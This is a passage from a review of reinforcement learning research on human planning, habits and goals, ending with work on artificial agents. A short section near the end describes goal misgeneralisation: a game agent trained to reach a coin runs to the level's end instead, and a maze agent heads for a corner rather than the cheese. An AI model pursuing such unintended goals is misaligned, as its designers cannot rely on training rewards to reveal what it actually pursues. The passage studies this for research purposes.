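and assumed that people usually, but not always, pick the choice with the higher $Q$. In the example, with $\beta$ (how reliably the person picks the better choice) set to 5, a purely model-free person repeats A 73% of the time, a purely model-based person 40% of the time, and someone with a $w$ of 0.5 about 57% of the time. If the participant does repeat A, that is slight evidence for a low $w$. A computer multiplies the probabilities of all the choices the person made and searches for the settings that make the product as large as possible. The full model also has learning rates, a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward, and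 a setting for how much the first choice learns from the final reward rather than from the value of the screen it led to.

The median $w$ was 0.39, so the typical participant gave 61% of the weight to model-free values. The mixture fitted better overall than four simpler versions, including a pure planner and a pure model-free learner.

The scans cast doubt on the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, which normally follows reward prediction errors, also reflected model-based predictions, especially in people whose choices were more model-based. Researchers had assumed that these errors came from a purely model-free learner. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might help to train stored values, much as simulated experience does in Dyna. But brain scans of this kind can't show whether dopamine caused the activity.

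### Compulsive behaviour

The two-step task produces a score for each person, so psychiatrists could use it to test whether people with compulsive symptoms plan less. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) recruited 548 people online for the first experiment in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* and 1,413 for the second. Everyone did the task and filled in questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. The researchers controlled for age, gender and scores on a short IQ test.

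In the first experiment, people whose scores for obsessive-compulsive symptoms were one standard deviation higher showed 14% less model-based learning. Depression and anxiety scores were not significantly associated with model-based learning. The larger experiment replicated the result and found similar associations for eating disorders, impulsivity and alcohol addiction.

Symptoms overlap a lot between diagnoses, so Gillan and colleagues also looked for groups of answers that tended to go together across all 209 questions. They found three, which they labelled anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought. Only the last predicted reduced planning, by 17% for each standard deviation increase. The association is small, and in the first experiment the link with obsessive-compulsive symptoms just missed significance when the researchers used the full learning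 model instead of the simpler analysis. The second sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

A later online study of 285 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or both supports the focus on symptoms. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* reports that patients who rated themselves as more compulsive planned less, whichever diagnosis they had, and that a diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder made no difference by itself.

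The score measures how much people use the transitions, so a low score in compulsive people does not necessarily mean that they have stronger habits. It could be low because they rely on stored values, because they never worked out which character led where, or because they saw no point in planning.

### Planning with the wrong model

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt the standard interpretation when participants in a two-step task they had designed to study habits sometimes responded to reward in a way that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they concluded that people had misunderstood the task. When they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a physical cause for each event, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

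Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that a person can plan on every trial and still look like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning if their model of the task is wrong. Suppose the participant in the earlier example thinks that A and B sometimes swap destinations, and takes the latest transition as a sign of where A leads now. After winning on the blue screen, this person believes that A leads to blue 70% of the time. That makes A worth 0.64 and B worth 0.56, so planning leads the person to repeat A. Someone who did this on some trials and used the correct model on others would look partly model-free without storing any value for A.

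The best reply comes from people who received no explanation of the task. Castro-Rodrigues et al. (2022) gave 204 people a simplified version with circles on a screen, which they operated with arrow keys. The participants were 109 healthy volunteers, 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 49 with other mood or anxiety disorders. They had to learn from experience that their first choice affected which circle lit up next.

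If people naturally planned but used a wrong model, a planner with mistaken beliefs should have described their choices well. The researchers tried three such planners, and all fitted worse than the standard models. From the start, reward made people repeat their preceding choice, while the transition had no significant effect in the first session. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 healthy volunteers in the main version showed clear signs of planning. A version of the task that gave people more time to think produced much the same result.

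After the researchers explained the task, 21 of 41 healthy volunteers who had not been planning did so in the next session, compared with 1 of 16 who received no explanation. This supports Hare and Feher da Silva's view that instructions matter a great deal. It also suggests that people who don't know how a task works repeat choices that were rewarded, although the three mistaken planners cover only a few of the ways someone can misunderstand a task.

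Good instructions may not remove the mixture entirely. Another team gave the story version to 59 people and still found an effect of reward that looked model-free, even after excluding those who had answered questions about the task incorrectly.

With experience alone, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder made less progress than healthy volunteers in using the transitions. After the task was explained to them, their planning increased about as much as everyone else's. At least in this experiment, they seem to have had trouble discovering the task's structure rather than planning with it, which changes how we might interpret the link with compulsivity.

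### Simple rules that look like planning

The opposite mistake is also possible. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that treats the end of one trial as a cue for the next. It chooses A after a reward on pink or no reward on blue, and B after a reward on blue or no reward on pink.

This rule exactly matches the model-based column of the table. After choosing A, landing on blue and winning, the agent switches to B without working out where B leads. It has learned four stimulus-response links through model-free learning, where the stimulus is the place and result of the last trial. A well-trained animal could plausibly learn this rule.

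Analyzing earlier trials can expose the rule, because the agent's choice depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's values also reflect earlier rewards. A second agent, which kept a running estimate of which screen was currently better and had a fixed response for each possibility, was harder to distinguish from a planner. In simulations, Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models, but a researcher who had not thought of this agent would have classified it as a planner.

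They also found that planning brings almost no benefit in the original task. With the best settings, their model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and their simple model-free agent on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only at the second stage. A participant who doesn't plan may therefore have correctly noticed that planning isn't worth the effort. For the same reason, a low score in a psychiatric study needn't mean that the person can't plan.

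Akam and colleagues made planning more worthwhile by using 80/20 transitions, removing the second choice and making one screen clearly better than the other for long stretches. With these changes, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the changes also made the simple model-free agent look model-based in the standard analysis.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, explain a similar problem with fixed reward probabilities. Suppose pink gives a reward 80% of the time and blue 20%. A model-free learner soon prefers A, which usually leads to pink. Rewarded trials with common transitions, and unrewarded trials with rare ones, are then mostly trials on which it chose A. It was going to choose A again anyway, but it looks as if it repeats its choice because of the combination of reward and transition. Adding the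 participant's first choice and the screen they reached to the analysis removes this false signal. Feher da Silva and Hare recommend simulating both kinds of learner before running any new version of the task.

### Choosing two actions at once

Dezfouli and Balleine, who proposed that habits are sequences of actions, explain the model-free part of the mixture differently. A participant might decide on "A, then the left-hand character" as a single unit and carry it out whichever screen appears. If this person lands on blue through a rare transition and wins, they repeat the sequence, and so choose A again, because they plan over whole sequences and this one was rewarded.

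Morris and Cushman (2019) noticed in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that this explanation depends on how the task shows rewards. In the original version, every trial ends with either money or no money, and the two final pictures look the same whatever path led to them, so a planner only has to learn how often each sequence ends in money. If the result can instead be anything from −5 to 5 points, the planner would have to track 11 end states and 44 probabilities. It is much simpler to remember what each second-stage option is currently worth. A planner that does this credits a good result to the option that produced it and works out the best route back to that option, even if it considers whole sequences.

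In two experiments with points, people still tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a good result through a rare transition. They also showed signs of choosing sequences. Morris and Cushman conclude that people do both, so action sequences can't explain all the apparently model-free behaviour. Their argument assumes that participants represented the task in the simpler way. Someone who sorted results into "good" and "bad" could still behave like a participant in the original task.

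### How stable the scores are

Even if $w$ measured what researchers want, they would still need to estimate it accurately for each person. To check this, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, tested 554 people twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Participants were aged 14 to 24 at the first test. Estimates based only on choices were unstable between and within tests, and when the researchers simulated people with a known $w$, the fitting procedure did not recover it well.

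This is probably partly because few trials are informative. In 201 trials, a participant sees about 60 rare transitions, and only about half of these end in a reward. That leaves around 30 choices to show whether the person switches after a rare win, and people make some choices at random. A study with a thousand participants can still detect an average difference between groups, because the errors tend to cancel out, but the score would be much less reliable for a clinician assessing one patient.

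Shahar and colleagues obtained better estimates by using more trials and adding reaction times. People who plan tend to respond faster at the second stage after a common transition, because they expected that screen. But in the first session of the uninstructed experiment, people took 399 milliseconds to respond after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, even though their choices showed no significant use of the transitions. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues think the motor system had learned to prepare the next key press before people used the same knowledge to choose. A score that includes reaction times could therefore be more stable partly because it also measures this preparation.

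The model-free part of the score may also have little to do with habit. If it measured habit strength, we might expect it to grow with practice. Daw and colleagues saw no significant shift towards model-free choice over the session, and *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* followed 33 people through repeated training and found little change. But the drifting rewards give people a reason to keep planning, and the characters usually change sides from trial to trial, which prevents any one key press from becoming habitual. Gillan and colleagues point out that the model-based part of the score has predicted who will form habits in a separate task, so the measure has some connection to habit. However, that finding links habit to weak planning rather than to strong stored values.

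### Changing the rewards or the route

The two-step task distinguishes only two kinds of learner. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested for a third, intermediate kind, which stores predictions of future situations separately from their rewards.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* sets out the design. Suppose a participant sees a star, then a house, then a tree, and receives $10. In another sequence, a moon leads to a boat and then a rock, which pays $1. In the next phase, the participant sees only the last two pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes:

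- The rewards swap, so house and tree now pay $1, while boat and rock pay $10.
- The routes swap, so the house leads to the rock and $1, while the boat leads to the tree and $10.

The participant then chooses between starting at the star and starting at the moon, which is now worth more in both cases. A planner should switch to the moon both times, while a learner with only stored values should stay with the star because it has not revisited either starting point. An agent with a successor representation should switch only when the rewards change. When the routes change, it still predicts that the star leads to the tree, the same mistake the rat made with the swapped trays.

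In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better when the rewards changed than when the routes did. Neither a perfect planner nor a learner with only stored values would show this difference, so it is good evidence that people reuse something more flexible than a stored value. The researchers describe this reuse as a subtler, more cognitive kind of habit.

The result is weaker evidence about what people reuse. A planner could show the same pattern if it found new routes harder to learn than new rewards, or if it sometimes recalled the old route by mistake. A stronger test would check that people knew the new routes well and still failed to use them from the start.

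### Learning from reward without storing values

Anne Collins (2025) questions the model-free side of the mixture more directly. Collins reanalysed seven datasets from a simpler task, in which people learn by trial and error which key to press for each picture. A combination of working memory (the small amount of information a person can briefly keep in mind) and a habit that ignores outcomes fitted the choices better than value learning did.

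Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* summarises how working memory and habit work together. Working memory keeps track of which key was right for each picture, but only for a few pictures and only briefly. The habit strengthens whichever key the person pressed for a picture, right or wrong. Because working memory leads people to the right keys early on, the habit mostly strengthens correct responses. The resulting behaviour looks like gradual learning from reward, although neither part stores an average of past rewards. Miller and colleagues proposed this kind of habit, and working memory fills part of the role of their goal-directed controller.

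The choices people make after mistakes are the most useful for distinguishing the two theories. A wrong key press, like an unrewarded lever press, lowers a stored value but strengthens a habit that ignores outcomes. When there are only a few pictures, people remember the mistake and avoid it, so both theories can fit. When there are many, memory can't help much, so people should repeat the mistake less often if they rely on stored values and more often if they rely on habit.

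When there were many pictures, people did not avoid their earlier mistakes, which is hard to explain with a standard value-learning model. A model that learned from rewards but ignored missing rewards would fit better because it would not avoid mistakes either, although nothing in it would make it more likely to repeat them.

Collins's account may also apply to the two-step task. People could remember that their last first-stage choice led to a win and repeat it, which would produce the model-free pattern without a stored value. Researchers would have to test this separately, because the picture task has no second stage.

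### What a good fit can establish

Researchers who compare models choose the best of the candidates they thought of. To find out what the usual candidates leave out, Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the learning rule in cognitive models with a neural network, which learns that part from the data. If the new model predicts people's choices better, the old rule was missing something. They found that a single running average of reward for each option was not enough to explain people's choices.

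Such an average can hide whether payoffs are rising or falling. For example, if two options start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, payoffs of 4 and then 2 give one option a value of 2, and payoffs of 0 and then 4 give the other the same value. A person who remembers the payoffs may think the first option is getting worse and the second is improving, but a model that stores only the average must treat them alike. Both halves of the standard two-step model depend on such averages, because the planner also uses them to value the second-stage characters. If people remember more, fitting the model may wrongly attribute the effects of that memory to planning, model-free learning or a tendency to repeat choices.

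The procedure returns a value of $w$ even for someone who uses neither method. The settings also may not correspond to separate mechanisms. In the uninstructed experiment, explaining the task increased the model-based weight, as expected, but it also changed how the supposedly model-free part learned from the final reward. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues saw no obvious reason for the second effect, but they suspect that the explanation made the two second-stage situations more distinct in people's minds, which would affect both kinds of learning.

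A model gains more support when it correctly predicts the effect of a change and its rivals predict something else. By that standard, the case for planning is fairly strong. About half of the people who had not been planning began to plan once they heard how the task worked, whereas learning a four-part rule from reward should have taken many more trials. The case for stored values is weaker. People repeat first choices that led to reward, even after rare transitions, and at least some of this tendency persists with better instructions and after the change to points. But working memory combined with repetition could produce the same behaviour, and the two-step experiments were not designed to rule that out.

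## Human experiments on planning and chosen goals

The two-step task is so small that a person can think through every possibility before choosing. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* notes that this is true of many tasks used to study planning, but not of most real problems. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from, and so does the opponent, so looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. People have to ignore most of them. Which ones they ignore depends partly on their goal, which researchers usually choose for them.

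### Cutting off branches after a loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two buttons, each leading to a different box, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. Participants knew how many moves they had, from two to eight, and tried to finish with the highest total. The largest gain was always 140, but reaching it could require taking a large loss first. This loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third.

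The researchers suspected that people prune, meaning that they stop thinking about a sequence once they reach a large loss. Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another earns 20. Someone who considers the whole first route values it at 70. Someone who stops at the loss half the time values it, on average, at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, so they take the 20 and earn 50 less than they could have. If the loss is 100, the same pruning makes them earn 20 less, and if it is 140, they lose nothing by pruning.

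Huys and colleagues fitted models in which people could stop searching at any point. In 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere, a pattern called pruning. The best model predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for one that always searched to the end. A model-free learner fitted far worse than a planner that sometimes stopped early. People weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but pruning improved the fit even after the researchers allowed for this.

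Huys and colleagues call the pruning Pavlovian, meaning that it is an automatic reaction to something good or bad and persists even when it doesn't help. Their main evidence is that the estimated tendency to prune was about the same in all three groups, although pruning cost money in only two of them. With about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between groups.

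A second automatic influence looks more like a stored value. One box usually led to the large gain, so people moved there 90% of the time when they had moves to spare. With only one move left, moving there lost 20 and the alternative gained 20, yet people still chose that box about 40% of the time. They seem to have been drawn to it because it had been good on average, even though they planned most of their other moves.

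People with more depressive symptoms tended to prune more after large losses. All the volunteers were healthy and their symptoms were mild, so the result may not apply to people with depression.

### Paying for each look ahead

Pruning can also be a sensible way to save effort. Keramati and colleagues' agent decides before planning whether it is worth the time. Resource-rational planning extends this idea to each step of the search, so the agent looks further along a path only if the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the effort of looking.

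Suppose you have found a path worth 10, and another path is worth 5 so far with one state still hidden. That state is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10, so the second path will turn out to be worth −5, 0, 10 or 15. You would switch only in the last case, gaining 5, so looking at the hidden state is worth 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 on average. If the second path were worth −5 so far, it could reach 5 at most, and looking would be worth nothing. The agent prunes that path because it can't beat the first, whether or not it contains a large loss.

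Researchers can't observe these steps directly, so one group developed a task, Mouselab-MDP, in which people look ahead by clicking. Participants planned three moves for a cartoon spider on a web with hidden gains and losses. They could reveal a state by clicking on it, but had to wait three seconds after each click. The researchers compared these clicks with those of an optimal planner that incurred a fixed penalty for each click.

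In the first experiment, 95 people solved 25 problems each. They clicked on one of the most promising paths 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They earned 4.94 points more per problem than random clicking would have, and 0.92 points less than the best possible result for the number of clicks they made. The optimal planner described 45 people best, while 41 were closer to a simpler rule of always extending the path that looked best.

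In a second experiment with 298 people, the researchers varied where large gains and losses could occur. When these came at the start of each path, people tended to check all the first states before going deeper. When they came at the end, people followed a path to its end even if it began with a small loss. A third experiment let 291 people click anywhere, and those who knew the large amounts came last usually looked at the end first. Without a reason to start at the end, people mostly searched forwards from the start, even though the optimal planner had no preference for doing so.

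This flexibility is hard to reconcile with automatic pruning, but the two tasks differed. In the clicking task, the early losses that people ignored were tiny, and everything they had found stayed on the screen. Huys and colleagues' volunteers faced large losses and had to search in their heads. People may adapt their search well until a large loss interrupts it or they have too much to remember.

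The same trade-off may apply outside the laboratory. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players' thinking time reflects how much they could gain from thinking longer.

### Searching further with practice

In lever experiments, practice often makes behaviour less sensitive to its outcome. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, found that practice can also make people plan more. Their participants played a two-player game on a board of four rows and nine columns, in which the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions before it ends.

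Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, then searches ahead from the moves that look best. It prunes poor moves and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as an inattentive person might. The researchers measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the search. They fitted the model to the moves of 30 people who played against computers over five sessions.

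Search depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, and people overlooked fewer patterns. Between the first and last sessions, their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The researchers attribute about 36 points of this to deeper search and 46 to better attention. People also played faster in later sessions, so they weren't searching deeper because they took longer. Search depth also increased, and oversights decreased, among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games.

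Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. The model estimated that they searched further when they had more time, as a measure of planning should show. But they didn't play any better, perhaps because they also seemed to overlook more patterns at the longest time limit.

The estimated depths of four to six moves probably overstate how many moves people plan in detail. Players reported looking less far ahead, and the estimates fell when van Opheusden and colleagues let the model stop searching once further search was unlikely to change its choice. Estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of stopping rules, so the increase is more trustworthy than the depth estimates.

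*Searching for answers* (2023) relates the study to an old debate about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or search further ahead. The two explanations are compatible, since quicker recognition could let better players examine more positions in the same time. These players were also better at reconstructing the relevant patterns from memory.

The difference from the lever experiments fits Daw and colleagues' uncertainty rule. A rat returns to the same lever hundreds of times, but a player rarely sees the same crowded board twice and so has little experience from which to learn its value. The player can still store the values of particular patterns and use them where the search ends, which is one of the ways Daw and colleagues suggested combining planning with cached values.

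### Leaving obstacles off the map

All these methods shorten the search through a given problem. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people also simplify the problem itself before or while they plan. Ho and colleagues call the simplified version a construal. In value-guided construal, a person chooses the construal that best balances the quality of the resulting plan against the complexity of the construal.

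In their maze experiments, a construal $c$ is the set of obstacles a person includes in a mental map. Its value is

$$\text{value}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified map, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles on the map. Each step in the maze costs 1 and so does each obstacle included.

Suppose a short corridor of 6 steps and a long one of 10 both lead to the goal. Obstacle A completely blocks the short corridor, and obstacle B stands in a corner away from both. Ignoring discounting, the four possible maps give these results:

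| Obstacles on the map | Corridor chosen | Result in the real maze | Value of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | Stuck at A | Very low |
| B | Short | Stuck at A | Very low |
| A | Long | Arrives in 10 steps | −10 − 1 = −11 |
| A and B | Long | Arrives in 10 steps | −10 − 2 = −12 |

The best map includes A and leaves out B. The person should therefore remember A even though they never go near it, because A is why they took the other corridor.

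In the first experiment, 161 participants each solved 12 mazes, each with a different arrangement of seven obstacles. After every maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and their ratings broadly matched the model. A stricter experiment with 78 people used mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. After each maze, participants chose which of two locations had contained an obstacle. Whether the model included an obstacle predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

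To check whether some obstacles were just easier to notice, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of crumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered. In another version, people had to move the mouse over obstacles to see them, and they looked more often and for longer at those the model included.

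Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including ones derived from tree search, the successor representation and distance from the route. Value-guided construal remained a significant predictor on all nine measures, and removing it always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. This is good evidence that people concentrate on what matters for the plan, although it doesn't show how they find out what matters. The model examines every possible map, so with seven obstacles it plans 128 times, when using the full map would mean planning only once. People must have a method that takes less computation, and Ho and colleagues leave finding it to later work. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the model in reverse, to infer from people's behaviour what they tend to overlook.

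### The goals that experiments take for granted

In all these studies, the researchers told participants what to aim for. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue that most research on learning does the same, and that researchers tend to ignore the goals people already have. This can be a problem. In the snack experiments, for example, a participant who was full might still have wanted to collect food for later.

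Molinaro and Collins argue more broadly that a goal affects all the main parts of a reinforcement learning problem. For example, two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing, attend to different things, consider different actions and find different outcomes rewarding. If researchers treat the states, actions and rewards as fixed, they leave out much of what needs explaining. Molinaro and Collins suggest studying the choice of a goal like any other choice based on value, but acknowledge that this may be circular, since goals also help to determine what people value. Gershman's subjective functions are one attempt to describe that choice formally.

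Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, found a case where ignoring the goal had misled researchers. Most earlier experiments asked people to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option was also the one that fitted the instructions. In three behavioural experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, Frömer and colleagues sometimes asked for the worst option instead. How well an option fitted the request explained people's choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was. The team also found separate brain signals of expected reward.

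### When a picture counts as a reward

A goal can give value to something that had none. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) used unfamiliar images as feedback in a learning task. People learned from these images as they would from ordinary rewards, and the images produced reward-like signals in brain circuits associated with dopamine. Activity in prefrontal areas involved in deliberate control suggested that these areas may help assign the value.

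In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) tried to explain a drawback of this ability. Their participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned a point. In others, participants first saw two abstract images labelled "goal" and "nongoal", and a correct press produced the goal image. They also had to press another key whenever they received a point or a goal image, which showed whether they had recognised their success.

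In the first experiment, with 54 people, each goal block used between one and four pairs of images. People learned better from points than from even a single goal image. They learned less well as the number of pairs increased, even though they needed to remember only one pair at a time and recognised their successes about equally well in every condition. Molinaro and Collins think people were trying to keep the whole set of goals in working memory, which left less room for learning the keys.

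They propose that people can reduce this burden by replacing the individual images with a simple rule, which they call a compressed reward function. The second experiment tested this with 51 people and figures that varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified every goal. In others, people had to consider all three features. For example, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals, and each goal appeared equally often, but people learned the keys better when one feature was enough to identify the goals.

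People were also much better at recognising goals in the simpler blocks, so misread feedback could explain some of the difference. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for recognition errors, so misread feedback is unlikely to explain all of it. In a further experiment, showing goals more often didn't improve learning when there were too many to remember. In another, people learned less well when the same image was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others. Repetition alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a goal easy to use.

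People who responded faster to goal images also tended to learn the keys better. A model in which this speed affected the learning rate fitted better than one in which it affected the randomness of choices, so the difference in performance probably arises when people learn from feedback rather than when they choose a key. Learning the keys could also make people respond faster, because they expect to succeed, so the direction of cause is less clear. Molinaro and Collins haven't modelled how people find the rule.

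### Persisting for too long

Once people have a goal, they can be slow to give it up. Holton, Grohn and colleagues studied this with a fishing game in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024). Thirty participants chose on each turn between amounts of fish, crab and octopus, and earned a reward only when they filled a net. The net could hold just one kind of seafood, so switching to another meant throwing away what they had collected. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped.

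Suppose a net holds 100 units and already contains 60 units of fish. If the fish offer drops to 5 per turn, filling the net will take eight more turns. If crab is available at 25 per turn, starting over with crab will take only four, so the player should switch. The researchers compared people with a planner that simulated possible future offers and chose the goal it expected to fill the net fastest. This planner described people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people stayed with their current goal longer than it would have, especially as the net filled up.

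Attention may partly explain why people persist too long with a goal. In a separate session, participants had to remember where symbols for the three kinds of seafood had briefly appeared on a screen. They knew that this had no effect on the offers, but they still remembered the location of their current goal better than the others, and this memory improved the longer they pursued the goal. People with a stronger memory bias also tended to persist too long in the game (correlation of 0.50).

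The same pattern appeared in their choices. As a net filled up, people responded less both to a fall in the current offer and to a better offer elsewhere, but their response to the better offer weakened more. They could still become frustrated with their goal after they had largely stopped being tempted by alternatives.

Between choices, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain, tracked progress towards the goal. Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to this area persisted less and performed better as a result. Persistence may still be useful in everyday life. The study's planner could compare alternatives without effort, but for people this takes effort and can distract them from finishing anything.

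### Which theories can account for the results

A reinforcement learning account of these experiments needs a planner that controls its own search, which Daw and colleagues' original planner doesn't do. Keramati and colleagues' agent decides only whether to plan. Resource-rational planning also explains which possibilities people examine and when they stop, but it needs an additional influence to explain why Huys and colleagues' participants kept pruning when it cost them money.

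The account must also let the planner choose how to represent the problem. A successor representation or Piray and Daw's default representation can reduce the computation that planning requires, but neither explains why someone would leave a visible obstacle out of a particular plan. Value-guided construal explains this by changing which causes and effects the planner considers. Amir and colleagues' telic states go further by letting the goal determine which experiences count as the same, but their theory has not yet been tested against data like these.

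Rewards that depend on a goal are easier to accommodate. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, reaching any current goal earns a reward of 1, so a goal image can train stored values in the same way as food or money. This framework leaves out the effort of remembering the goal and recognising success. Collins's combination of working memory and repetition is a natural place to add that effort, and the model that Molinaro and Collins fitted already includes a habit that outcomes don't affect.

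Persistence is harder to attribute to one theory. A habit of repeating the last choice could produce some of it, since someone with a nearly full net of fish has usually just chosen fish several times. So could a penalty for leaving a default policy. But neither explains why the alternatives lose influence faster than the current goal, or why people remember the goal's location better in an unrelated task. Explaining those results also requires a change in attention as the person makes progress.

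These findings also make devaluation tests harder to interpret. If people store a simple rule for recognising success, they may keep applying it after their goal has changed. They could then plan carefully towards an outcome they no longer have a reason to want, and an experimenter who counted only their responses would probably call this behaviour a habit.

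## Tests of planning and goal pursuit in artificial agents

Researchers have to infer how people plan from clicks, choices and memory tests. In an artificial neural network, they can read the activity of every unit and change it to see the effect. They also know which rewards the network received in training, but those rewards don't always reveal what it has learned to pursue.

### Planning that nobody built in

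In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next, on the two-step task. When they tested the network with its connections held constant, its choices still adapted to the latest rewards. The choices also followed the model-based pattern. For example, the network switched after a win that came from a rare transition.

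Such behaviour doesn't prove that a network looks ahead. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that tracked which screen was better and had a fixed response for each case, and it made much the same choices.

A year later, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The network had no explicit model of the puzzle and no search procedure, but it did several rounds of computation before each move and performed better when given more rounds. This looks like planning, though a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

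In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a network of this kind. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

The first tests used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a specific fact from a network's activity. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto a given square and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. The puzzle had 64 squares, and each probe used only the 32 activity values for the square in question. These probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network must have already computed much of the answer.

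When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In a few examples, the network formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves.

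A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path and normally took the short one. They added the activity pattern that the probe associated with "never step here" to the squares of the short path. They also added the pattern for stepping in the long path's direction at the start of that path. The agent then solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect only about 30% of the time. Edits to the planned route of a box succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, also well above the rate for random patterns.

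This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes largely from individual examples. The team also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design, but left open whether networks in general learn to plan.

A model-free training algorithm can therefore produce an agent that plans, and an agent trained with a model may not plan when it acts. A Dyna agent, for example, learns partly from a model but chooses actions using stored values. Researchers have to test or inspect the agent itself to find out how it chooses.

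### Running right or seeking the coin

An agent can also plan skilfully towards something its designers didn't intend. In the best-known example, published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, an agent learned to play a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

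The agent's success in training could not have revealed the problem. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks coins earn the same rewards, so the rewards do not favour either. Even if the coin were somewhere else in 2% of levels, an agent that always ran right would lose at most 2% of its rewards.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained to find cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner of the agent's world in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. After further training, it went straight to the cheese. A test with the cheese in the corner would hardly distinguish the last two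 stages.

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show whether the agent has a habit of running right or the goal of reaching the end of the level. To tell these apart, researchers could put the end on the left. An agent that seeks the end should turn round, if it can recognise the end in its new place.

These tests change where an outcome is, so they resemble the experiments that swap the contents of two trays. Devaluing the coin would be harder. A rat can taste a spoiled pellet, but a game-playing network usually doesn't receive its reward function as an input, so it can't learn that coins are now worthless without more training. Language models allow a wider range of tests because they can take a goal from written instructions.

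### How hard a language model tries

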